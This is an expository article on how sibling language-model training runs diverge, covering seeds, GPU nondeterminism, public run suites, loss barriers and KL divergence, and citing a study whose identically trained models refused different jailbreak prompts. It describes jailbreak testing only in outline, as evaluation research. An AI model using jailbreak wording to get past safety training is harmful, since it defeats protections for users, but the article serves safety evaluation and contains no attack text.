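# Measuring behavioral divergence between sibling language model training runs

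## What are sibling training runs, and what is being compared?

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers judge a training run chiefly by its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the actual next token in text it has not seen. Training involves chance, so following the same recipe twice produces two different networks. Sibling training runs share an architecture and recipe but differ in random seed, hardware noise, or what happened after a shared checkpoint. Their losses are usually almost equal, but their behavior can still differ.

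In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, with the same seed, code and type of hardware. The runs ended with held-out losses of 2.649 and 2.652, a gap of about a quarter of the standard deviation between runs with different seeds. The researchers then gave both models the same safety training and tested each on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get it past a model's refusals. The two models' refusal rates across the prompts had a correlation of 0.85 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was about 0.98 between models whose safety training started from the same pretrained network.

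These two runs refuse different requests, but a developer who looked only at their losses would have called them interchangeable. Which measurement would have shown the difference?

Loss is a poor measure of divergence between sibling runs because it compares each model's predictions with the text, not with another model's predictions. Two models can have the same loss and make different errors. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that, for a period early in training, the predictions of runs with different seeds grew less alike even though every run's loss kept falling.

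### Where the differences come from

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a large corpus, which was 100 billion tokens for the models above. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not learned to behave as an assistant. Post-training teaches that behavior, usually by fine-tuning the base model on example conversations and then training it toward the kinds of response that people or other models preferred. Developers add examples of refusing harmful requests at this stage. They can save the network's weights at any point in either stage, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

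Chance enters pretraining mainly through the seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The seed determines the initialization (the random weights the network begins with) and the data order (the sequence in which training examples arrive). Either one alone seems to produce most of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for 300-million-parameter models, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of their final losses was 0.0082 when both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two had contributed independently, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Five runs are few for estimating a standard deviation, but *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found much the same in models'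 predictions. Changing both the data order and the initialization raised the disagreement between models by only about 4% compared with changing the initialization alone.

Fixing the seed does not remove chance either. Graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Engineers call this GPU nondeterminism. Chang and colleagues started three runs from identical weights with one seed and compared them step by step. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed, by two or three parts in a million. After a hundred steps, the difference had grown to about 2%. The two models described at the start ended pretraining with weights 93.5% as far apart as those of two runs with different seeds.

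### The ladder of kinship

The table below orders pairs of models by how much ancestry they share, from the closest to the most distant. In the table, a data recipe is a pretraining corpus together with its filtering, deduplication and mixing choices.

| Pair | What the two share | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model sampled twice | All weights | The random draws made while generating text |
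| Same-run copies | The base model and the post-training recipe | The post-training seed |
| Branches | One run up to a checkpoint | What happened after that checkpoint |
| Same-seed reruns | Data recipe, initialization and data order | Hardware noise, sometimes software |
| Same-recipe pair | Data recipe | The pretraining run and its seed |
| Cross-recipe pair | Architecture and training procedure | The data recipe and the pretraining run |

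Sampling one model twice gives a noise floor, the difference a metric shows when the model hasn't changed. Chang and colleagues drew 20 responses per prompt and compared refusal profiles, each a list of one model's refusal rates on every prompt in a fixed set. They estimated that two profiles of a single model would correlate at only 0.935 to 0.953, so an uncorrected correlation of 0.94 between siblings would be no evidence of a difference. Same-run copies, which they call MZ (monozygotic) twins, give a more demanding floor because they also include the randomness of post-training. A difference between two models has to exceed this second floor before it can be attributed to pretraining.

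Branches can fork at any point in training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how fast the disagreement between them shrinks as the fork moves later. They forked small character-level models at several points, trained the continuations on the same remaining data in different orders, and compared the results with fully independent runs. If *f* is the fraction of training that the branches share, sharing it removes roughly 0.857 × *f*^0.445 of the disagreement found between independent runs. A fork halfway through removes about 63%, and a fork with a tenth of the run left would remove about 82%, by extrapolation. Even sharing only the first half percent of training removes about 8%, by the same formula. The formula must fail near the end of training, because it predicts that two identical models would still have 14% of the disagreement.

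Same-seed reruns seem closely related, but they share no trained weights. On jailbreak prompts, Chang and colleagues found that their similarity was much closer to that of same-recipe pairs than to that of same-run copies. Cross-recipe pairs are not siblings, but they provide a useful comparison. If siblings differ nearly as much as models trained on different data, the difference between siblings is too large to ignore. Pairs with more shared ancestry may not score as more similar on every metric. On harmless prompts, for example, the refusal profiles of same-seed reruns correlated at 0.82, below the 0.85 of same-recipe pairs.

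### Public suites of sibling runs

Comparing siblings requires several pretraining runs of the same recipe. Developers rarely pay to repeat a run, but a few research groups have done so and published the results.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 runs of BERT-Base, an older language model that fills in masked words. Each run has its own initialization and data order, and five of them come with 28 intermediate checkpoints each. The group wanted to separate conclusions about the artifact, a single checkpoint, from conclusions about the procedure, the architecture, data and training method that produced it. Researchers usually want the second kind, but an experiment on one checkpoint supports only the first. Safety evaluations that test one checkpoint have the same limitation. BERT does not write replies, though, so its sibling runs cannot differ in what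 they refuse.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family of text-generating models. The new runs use nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, so each size has ten siblings, including the original run. Every run has 154 checkpoints, which makes the suite well suited to following siblings as they diverge. The suite contains only base models.

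*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) also varied the data. Its suite has 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three seeds, with each seed setting both initialization and data order. Only the 1B size has three full runs per recipe. At smaller sizes, the group stopped the second and third seeds at a cutoff tied to the compute of the 1B model, but Chang and colleagues found that three of the four such runs they used at 150M and 300M had trained past their normal end. Anyone comparing siblings below 1B therefore has to check which checkpoints match. At 1B, Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the 75 base models with two seeds and released all 150 models as a public set of siblings with safety training.

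Two other sets of runs vary only part of what a seed controls. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, released twenty more 1B models, ten that differ only in initialization and ten that differ only in data order. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7B models with the Llama 2 architecture on 210 billion tokens, keeping the data order fixed and changing only the initialization seed. They saved 21 checkpoints of each run, but van der Wal and colleagues note that these are not public. Each run took roughly 15,000 A100 GPU hours, so few others will repeat the experiment. The largest siblings that outsiders can download from these suites have about 1B parameters, far fewer than the models in everyday use.

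### Dispositions, capabilities and average scores

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering users who are wrong. A capability is what a model can do under favorable conditions. Models with the same capability can have different dispositions. For example, two siblings may both know how to write out a dangerous procedure, but one refuses and the other complies. Testing a disposition requires observing what a model actually does across many occasions, rather than the best it can do, which is what a capability test measures.

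Average scores also hide dispositions, since two models can each refuse 50 of 100 requests without refusing any of the same ones. Ordinary benchmarks show a milder version of this. Across the ten 7B runs of Madaan and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds stayed below one percentage point on every benchmark except the two smallest, which have 100 and 164 questions. Models with such similar averages can still disagree on many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values around 0.5 at the end of training. On four-choice questions with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two seeds give the same answer about 62% of the time. The models in that study are much smaller than 7B and get many questions wrong, so agreement at 7B may well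 be higher.

Average scores can also vary between siblings. At 1B parameters, Magnusson and colleagues saw standard deviations between seeds of up to 2 points for some recipes. Part of such a spread may not reflect lasting differences between siblings, since Heineman and colleagues found that scores on ARC Challenge, a science quiz, spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1B training. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes 1.3B models whose benchmark accuracy varied greatly across seeds, even with the data order fixed, while their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) stayed relatively stable. So siblings with the same loss may not have the same capabilities, let alone the same dispositions.

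Differences in disposition are harder to detect than differences in test scores, partly because the situations that reveal them may be rare. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts will miss it about nine times in ten. Average loss is even less sensitive. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the held-out text marks the choice between refusing and complying, and one sibling gives that token 150 times the probability the other does. This changes the average loss by only about 0.00005. The standard deviation between seeds in the models that Chang and colleagues studied is 0.0125, about 250 times as large.

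The disposition may also not exist yet at the time of measurement. A base model has no settled habit of refusing, so two base models can look alike and still differ after the same safety training. Chang and colleagues cite Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), who worked with branches that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining tokens. The branches refused alike after the first stage of post-training but differently after all of it. It is therefore safer to attribute a disposition such as refusal to a base model together with a post-training recipe than to the base model alone.

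### What each metric needs

The available metrics require different levels of access to the models. Anyone with the weights can compute any other data a metric needs, but a customer of a commercial model may see only the text it generates.

Output text is enough to compare refusal profiles or compute a disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models' chosen outputs differ. KL divergence, the average extra log-loss from predicting one model's outputs with another model's probabilities, also requires next-token probabilities and a common tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues list the need for a common tokenizer as a limitation, but it is a minor one for siblings, since a shared recipe normally includes the tokenizer. All of these metrics measure behavior directly, but only on the prompts someone chose to include.

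Other metrics require activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Similarity scores compare how two models represent the same inputs. Researchers can also build a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from activations) or a steering vector (a direction added to activations to change behavior) on one sibling and test it on the other. To compare internal mechanisms, they must be able to change activations during a computation as well as read them. These methods might reveal a tendency that no test prompt has triggered, provided that internal similarity corresponds to similarity in behavior.

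Measuring a loss barrier requires access to the weights, because the barrier is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two models' weights. The most resource-intensive comparison is to fine-tune both siblings on the same examples and compare the results, which requires the ability to train them. It is also the most direct way to find a difference that so far exists only in how the two models would respond to new training.

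## What does a loss barrier say about behavior, and what can it miss?

Two siblings have the same number of weights, so researchers can mix the matching weights in varying proportions and run each mixture as a model. The loss barrier is how much worse the worst mixture predicts text than the siblings themselves do. Researchers mostly use it to find out whether they can merge two models by averaging. Some have also treated it as a sign of whether two models work in the same way, which is the use relevant to dispositions.

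### Computing the barrier

Let *A* and *B* stand for the two models' weights and *L* for the average loss on some fixed text. Then

barrier(*A*, *B*) = max over *a* in [0, 1] of { *L*((1 − *a*)*A* + *aB*) − [(1 − *a*)*L*(*A*) + *aL*(*B*)] }

To compute the barrier, a researcher moves *a* from 0 to 1 in small steps, such as 0.1, and measures the loss of the mixed weights at each step. The term in square brackets is the loss expected if it changed evenly from one model's value to the other's, and the barrier is the largest amount by which the measured loss exceeds that term. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses this form, while *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the plain average of the two models' losses. The two versions can differ by at most half the gap between those losses. That limit is about 0.0017 for the two same-seed reruns that Chang and colleagues compared.

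When the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the two models linearly mode connected and usually conclude that they lie in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss stays low. Some groups measure the loss on training data and others on test data or WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles), so barriers from different papers are seldom comparable.

Low barriers typically appear when two models share the early part of their training, as branches do, or when someone has rearranged the weights of one to match the other, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026). *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats a well-known experiment on image classifiers, in which one network trains for a while and then splits into two siblings. The later the split, the lower the loss along the line between them, and the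 split doesn't have to come very late for the barrier to disappear.

### Where barriers have tracked behavior

The best evidence that a barrier carries information about behavior is several years old and comes from text classifiers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained BERT. They are branches because they differ only in the fine-tuning seed, which sets the data order and the initial weights of the final layer. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions are duplicates (QQP), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

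Classifiers with similar scores on such tasks can rely on different shortcuts. To tell them apart, the group used diagnostic sets, which contain examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The diagnostic set for MNLI is HANS. One part of it consists of pairs like "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog", where a classifier that only checks for shared words will wrongly predict that the second sentence follows from the first.

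Juneja and colleagues took the five models with the highest accuracy on that part of HANS and the five with the lowest, and mixed the weights of pairs of models. On ordinary MNLI text, models in the same group were well connected, but the loss rose between models from different groups. They also sorted all the MNLI models into two clusters by the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated sentences as unordered sets of words. A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of its minimum, which is roughly how fast the loss rises around the model's weights. On QQP, the clusters predicted accuracy on questions with rearranged words. On CoLA, models outside the main cluster were extremely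 rare.

This is close to what a metric for dispositions should do, because the group measured loss on ordinary text and learned something about behavior on unusual text. The measurement also helped predict early in fine-tuning which cluster a model would end up in. Models near the middle of a cluster moved further into it as fine-tuning continued, and only those near the boundary crossed it.

The result is weaker than it looks, though. A word-overlap shortcut, unlike a disposition that shows on one prompt in 10,000, probably affects how a classifier handles a large share of its inputs. The two clusters also differed in ordinary MNLI accuracy, so ordinary scores already partly distinguished them. The standard barrier gave weaker clusters than the convexity gap, while plain distance between the weights did about as well as the gap. And when the group interpolated between two shortcut-reliant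 models, the loss on HANS fell considerably away from the endpoints, even though such pairs were well connected on MNLI. So the loss on ordinary text can stay nearly flat along a path while the loss on the diagnostic set changes a lot.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, made the more general claim that two models must use different mechanisms if they lack a linear connection after allowing for the architecture's symmetries. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' losses unharmed. To train models that differ in this way, they added a small box to each image in a standard dataset, with its position indicating the correct label. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it ignored it. They found no low-loss straight path between the two kinds of network, even after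 reordering neurons.

A barrier that remains after every legitimate rearrangement of the weights would be evidence of different mechanisms, but the absence of a barrier would not show that the mechanisms are the same. The path also has to be straight, because Lubana and colleagues easily found curved low-loss paths between the network that used the box and the one that ignored it. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports much lower barriers than earlier work by adding a learned bend to the path. Given Lubana and colleagues' result, such a path is weak evidence that the two models behave alike.

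Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how small a disturbance produces a barrier. They made two copies of an image classifier, disturbed one copy once, and then trained both with the same data order and no hardware noise. At initialization, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied after 0.5% of training. After the halfway point, only very large ones, a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier. GPU nondeterminism disturbs a run from its first step, so same-seed reruns should probably show barriers similar to those between runs with different seeds.

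The group also compared the final networks by the distance between their weights, the barrier after reordering neurons, and the similarity of their internal representations. Larger barriers went with less similar representations. But networks with no barrier between them still had somewhat different representations. The group says this is probably because such networks can perform differently on individual examples. For someone looking for differences in disposition, that explanation matters more than the correlation.

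In these experiments, the distance between weights predicted the barrier well for image classifiers but predicted little or nothing for fine-tuned BERT and OLMo models. This fits poorly with the finding of Juneja and colleagues that weight distance sorted their classifiers about as well as the convexity gap. Longer pretraining also did not always make fine-tuning more stable. On two of the BERT tasks, the barriers were largest for models that started from the final pretrained checkpoint. Even copies from the same run may therefore have barriers between them, so a researcher has to measure that noise floor rather than assume it is zero.

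### High barriers between models that behave alike

A barrier can also be high between two models that compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has one input *x* and two hidden neurons. In model A, the first neuron computes max(0, *x*), the second computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is the first minus the second, which always equals *x*. Model B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match, so it also outputs *x*. Averaging the two models' weights gives each neuron an input weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the mixture outputs 0 for every input, which creates a large barrier between A and B.

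Neural networks have permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the neurons of any hidden layer, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A layer with 2,048 neurons has 2,048! possible orders, a number with almost 5,900 digits, and nothing in training pushes two runs with different seeds toward the same one.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have further symmetries. Attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, can be swapped within a layer. Inside a head, a transformation of one matrix can be cancelled by applying the inverse to a paired matrix. The residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, can be rotated if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. Symmetries beyond permutation now seem likely to play a critical role in transformers,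 although Lubana and colleagues thought this unlikely.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a corpus of books. The barrier between them was 4.35 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Reordering alone lowered it to 1.58, and allowing rotations as well lowered it to 0.41. Their method, learned matching, first aligns the weights directly, then adjusts the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of the mixtures. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to independently trained public models with up to about 7 billion parameters, and improved it by adjusting both models instead of one. The table gives the barriers in nats, with the first column from Theus and colleagues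 and the other two from Li and Shen.

| Alignment | Small GPT-2-style pair | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.35 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching, without using the loss | 1.57 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching, one model adjusted | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Learned matching, both adjusted | not tested | 0.18 | 0.23 |

None of these alignments changes what either model outputs, so at 1B, about 95% of the original barrier came from how the two models' weights happened to be arranged. A barrier of 4.60 multiplies perplexity by about 100, which makes the mixture close to useless as a language model, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how differently the two models behave.

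A loss barrier measured without first aligning the two networks reveals little about how sibling runs differ in behavior. Two of the released runs that Chang and colleagues studied, which have different pretraining seeds, have weights with a cosine of 0.0004, so their weights are practically unrelated. The cosine between the original run and one of its same-seed reruns is 0.110. Mixing either pair without alignment adds half of one network to half of another that stores its computations in different places. The barrier would very likely be high for both pairs, regardless of which requests the models refuse, and nearly as high as for models trained on different data.

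Alignment removes most of this problem, but the remaining barrier is hard to interpret because the search may have missed a better alignment. The measured value is only an upper bound on the barrier under the best alignment. Weight matching slightly raised the barrier for Pythia 1B, and someone who had stopped there could have concluded that the two models had learned different functions. Kwok and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their image classifiers because reordering neurons did not lower the barriers. They acknowledge that a better method might lower them but consider this unlikely, because reordering usually helps at least a little between networks with different initial weights, and theirs started with identical weights. This argument is reasonable for their networks but would be weaker for transformers, where reordering is only one of several symmetries.

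The barrier also depends on other factors unrelated to behavior. Li and Shen found that the aligned barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9B but was much higher for OLMo at 7B, and they suggest training data, initialization and optimization as possible reasons. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that making networks wider improves their mixtures even without reordering. A difference in barrier between two model families or sizes is therefore poor evidence that they differ in how consistently they behave.

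### Low barriers between models that behave differently

For dispositions, the opposite error is more serious. A barrier is built from average losses, which barely register a rare disposition.

Suppose two siblings make identical predictions except on one token in 100,000, where the text records a refusal. One sibling gives the observed token a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their losses on that token differ by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 nats, but their mean losses differ by only about 0.000022, which is about 1/570 of the standard deviation of 0.0125 that Chang and colleagues found between seeds. A computer can measure loss on a fixed text precisely enough to detect this gap, but nothing would distinguish it from the many harmless differences of the same size.

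The barrier may not show even that much, because the formula subtracts the average loss of the two endpoints. On the rare token, the endpoint losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. If the halfway mixture gives the token a probability of 0.3, its loss is also 1.20 and the token adds nothing to the barrier. If the mixture gives it 0.5, the token lowers the curve slightly. Two models can have opposite habits and a barrier of zero, as long as the habit changes smoothly along the line between them. KL divergence compares the two models' predictions directly, so the difference does not cancel, although averaging can dilute it just as much.

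The one exception is that a mixture could be confidently wrong on the rare tokens, giving them a far lower probability than either endpoint does, which would raise the barrier. The effect is small at this frequency. If the mixture gave each rare token a probability of one in a million, the barrier would rise by about 0.00013, a hundredth of the standard deviation between seeds. To raise it by a full standard deviation, the mixture would need a loss of about 1,250 nats on each of these tokens, which no working model comes near. With one such token in 1,000, a probability of about one in a million would be enough to do this. So the exception can matter for habits that show up fairly often, but a modest set of test prompts would also reveal those habits.

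The choice of evaluation text can also hide behavioral differences. WikiText consists of encyclopedia articles and contains hardly any requests that a model might refuse, so a barrier measured on it can be near zero even if two assistants respond differently to dangerous requests. Branches are the most likely runs to have low barriers but different dispositions. The branches that Lu, Tang and Cavallaro studied split in the last 1% of pretraining, yet they refused differently after full post-training. If the pattern from image classifiers holds for them, the barrier between their base models should be low.

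### Barriers on targeted prompts

The formula works for any text, not just encyclopedia articles, so a researcher could measure the barrier on jailbreak prompts followed by refusals, or replace the loss with a refusal rate and record that rate along the line.

This would remove the dilution. In the example above, the siblings would differ on every token tested, and their mean losses would differ by 2.2 nats instead of 0.000022. But the researcher would see this difference by testing the two endpoints, without mixing any weights, and the barrier could still be zero for the reason just given. Targeting also requires knowing in advance which prompts matter, which is often the hard part. If the score is a loss, the researcher must also choose a reference reply, and a model that refuses in different words will score badly against it.

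A targeted barrier could add information about models that already behave alike. If two siblings both refuse a request but their mixture complies, the siblings may refuse through different mechanisms, or they may store the same mechanism in different places. Telling these cases apart would require aligning the two models, but the alignment methods above were fitted to lower the loss on general text and may not line up whatever produces refusals.

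The closest existing experiment, in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), scores a trained behavior instead of loss along the straight line between two trained states. In 18 models, it compares states trained for the same behavior from different seeds, scoring five points on the line. A related test covers models trained to reply in French, German or Spanish, with up to 11 models per language. It compares training on correct answers with training the model to imitate its own replies under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). At the midpoint, the rate of replies in the target language stayed above 0.87 in all 33 combinations of model and language. Moving the same distance in a random direction never preserved the behavior.

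These results make it plausible that a behavior can survive mixing even when two training runs reached it separately. They cannot show how well the method detects differences, because the test only included pairs in which both endpoints already produced the behavior. The models in each pair also differed only in their training after pretraining, so they are closer to copies from the same run than to models pretrained separately.

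No published study appears to report both loss barriers and dispositions for sibling pretraining runs, but the materials for one are available. Chang and colleagues have released post-trained siblings with refusal labels for every prompt, and Li and Shen have released code for aligning transformers of that size. To be informative, a study would need to align pairs from different pretraining runs and test whether the pairs with the lowest barriers also refuse the most similar sets of prompts. Without alignment, the barrier would probably do little more than separate same-run copies from all other pairs, which a record of the models' ancestry already does.

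## How far apart are siblings' predictions on held-out text?

To measure how far apart two siblings' predictions are, a researcher feeds both models the same text and, at every position, compares the probabilities they give to each possible next token. This avoids the main difficulty with loss barriers, because the result does not depend on how each network arranges its weights.

### KL divergence and its alternatives

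Let *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) be the probabilities that two models give to token *s* after the same preceding text. The KL divergence from the first model to the second is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) ln[*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. Averaging it over all positions in a test text gives the per-token KL divergence.

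The result depends on which model comes first. KL grows very large when the second model gives a tiny probability to a token that the first model often produces, and it is infinite if that probability is zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever model is listed first, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) uses it for these reasons and because it stays finite when researchers keep only the most likely tokens due to memory limits.

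The disagreement rate is cruder, since it counts only how often the two models' chosen outputs differ. For next-token predictions, the chosen output is usually the most likely token, but the rate also works for exam answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models that were not siblings, all with accuracy above 60%, disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 disciplines.

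These measures can rank pairs of models differently. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, "yes" and "no":

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "yes", first model | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Probability of "yes", second model | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| KL, first model to second (nats) | 0.0008 | 0.46 |
| KL, second model to first (nats) | 0.0008 | 1.18 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.0002 | 0.14 |
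| Likeliest token | Differs | Same |

Pair 1 is further apart by disagreement, but pair 2 is further apart by Jensen-Shannon or by KL in either direction. The better ranking depends on how people run the models. If the software always picks the most likely token, the models in pair 1 always answer differently and those in pair 2 never do. If it samples from the probabilities, the models in pair 1 behave almost identically, while in pair 2 the second model answers "no" 40 times as often as the first.

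### Why correlated surprisals can mislead

Another common approach is to compute the correlation between the two models' surprisals over a text. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that came next. Fehlauer and colleagues give two counterexamples that show why this correlation is a poor substitute for KL.

The first is a pair of untrained networks. Each gives nearly the same probability to every token, with small random deviations. The deviations in one network are unrelated to those in the other, so the correlation is near zero even though the two sets of probabilities are almost equal.

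The second is a pair of models that ignore context and predict from word frequencies alone, but at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. For these models, changing it multiplies every surprisal by one constant and adds another, so the correlation stays at 1 even though the predictions can differ a lot. For example, if one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, halving the temperature changes these to about 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015, and the KL divergence between the two versions is 0.22 nats. Siblings that differ mainly in confidence could therefore look identical by this measure.

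### How siblings diverge during training

Fehlauer and colleagues used KL to follow siblings from the PolyPythias suite through training. They took five seeds at each of the suite's five sizes and compared their predictions on 4,662 tokens from the validation set of the Pile, the corpus used to train these models. Their checkpoints start at step 0 and roughly double in spacing up to step 128,000. They found four phases:

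| Phase | Steps | Siblings' predictions | What the models are doing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Hardly change | Giving every token nearly equal probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Quickly become more alike | Learning overall word frequencies |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to about 2,000 | Quickly become less alike | Starting to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | From about 2,000 | Slowly become more alike, at larger sizes | Making better use of distant context |

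In the third phase, siblings' predictions move apart even though each sibling's loss is falling. Around step 256, all the siblings are equally bad at using context and predict from roughly the same word frequencies, so they agree. If one sibling then learns to predict how dates continue and another learns how quotations end, both losses fall and their predictions separate. Siblings that predicted perfectly would agree again, but these models stop far short of that.

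Larger models reconverged faster. In the smallest models, including 14M, the divergence mostly leveled off after step 2,000, and the KL between fully trained siblings was about as large as between untrained ones. The trend with size suggests that siblings at 1B and above should agree more closely, but the experiment only went up to 410M.

The 410M result probably understates how well normal siblings reconverge. One of the five seeds, seed 3, had a loss spike during training and ended up with unusual benchmark scores, and it appears in four of the ten possible pairs. The training schedule may also have influenced the boundaries between phases, since the learning rate was still rising until step 1,430. Fehlauer and colleagues mention this possibility.

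The general pattern appears in more than one kind of text and model. The group found similar phases on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. In the MultiBERTs, which have no checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000, they could see only the later divergence and reconvergence. Multiple-choice answers behave somewhat similarly. Van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between PolyPythias seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000 and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. Agreement measured by KL had already passed its peak by step 256, so multiple-choice answers can evidently keep becoming more alike for a while after next-token probabilities have begun to diverge.

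Divergence varied widely between kinds of token. By the end of training, siblings agreed closely on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions. They diverged most on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns and adjectives. On rare tokens, trained siblings were further apart than untrained ones. Function words are usually frequent, so one pattern might have explained the other, but a regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported both findings. Among the example tokens that Fehlauer and colleagues list, the largest KL is more than 200 times the smallest. The smallest values are mostly for easily guessed endings, such as the "'t" in a contraction, and the largest is for a fragment of a word in capital letters.

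The result does not show that siblings also differ most in rare dispositions. A refusal, for example, may begin with a very common word, such as "I". Sorting by token frequency would place that word among the stable ones, even though situations where the model has to choose it are rare.

### Estimating KL from whole texts

The per-token calculation requires both models' full probabilities at every position. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) introduced a cheaper estimate. For each model, the researcher records one number per text, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole text. The list of these numbers over a fixed set of texts is the model's log-likelihood vector. For any two models, subtract one vector from the other, and

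KL ≈ ½ × the variance of the differences

The computation grows with the number of models rather than the number of pairs, which made it possible to compare 1,018 models on 10,000 texts.

When two models' log-likelihoods differ only slightly, KL is about half the variance of the difference. Let *d* be the first model's log-likelihood minus the second's for a text drawn from the first model, so that KL is the average of *d*. Because the second model's probabilities add up to 1, the average of e^(−*d*) is also 1. For small *d*, e^(−*d*) is about 1 − *d* + *d*²/2, so the average of *d* is about half the average of *d*², which is nearly half the variance. KL is also half the variance for larger differences if they follow a normal distribution, as sums over many tokens often roughly do.

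In practice the texts come from a corpus rather than from either model, so the estimate also assumes that both models are close to the source of the text. The paper tested it on Llama 2 7B and its chat version. Across texts, the token-level form of the estimate had a correlation of 0.893 with the exact sum of per-token KL. Across pairs drawn from 287 models with the same tokenizer, the estimate had a correlation of 0.904 with a proxy for the KL between distributions over whole texts, which is too hard to compute exactly. These correlations show that the estimate ranks differences well, but they are weaker evidence that its absolute values are right, for the same reason that correlated surprisals are weak evidence of equal predictions.

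### How large is the difference between seeds?

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, applied this estimate to many kinds of pairs, using the same 10,000 texts from the Pile. They give KL in bits per byte of text, which allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers. These are some of their median values:

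| Pair | Median KL (bits per byte) |
| --- | --- |
| One run, 1,000 steps apart, in the last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| One run, 1,000 steps apart, in the first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Pythia 410M siblings with different seeds | 0.12 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.48 |
| Two models from the same family | 0.95 |
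| Two models drawn from all families | 2.2 |

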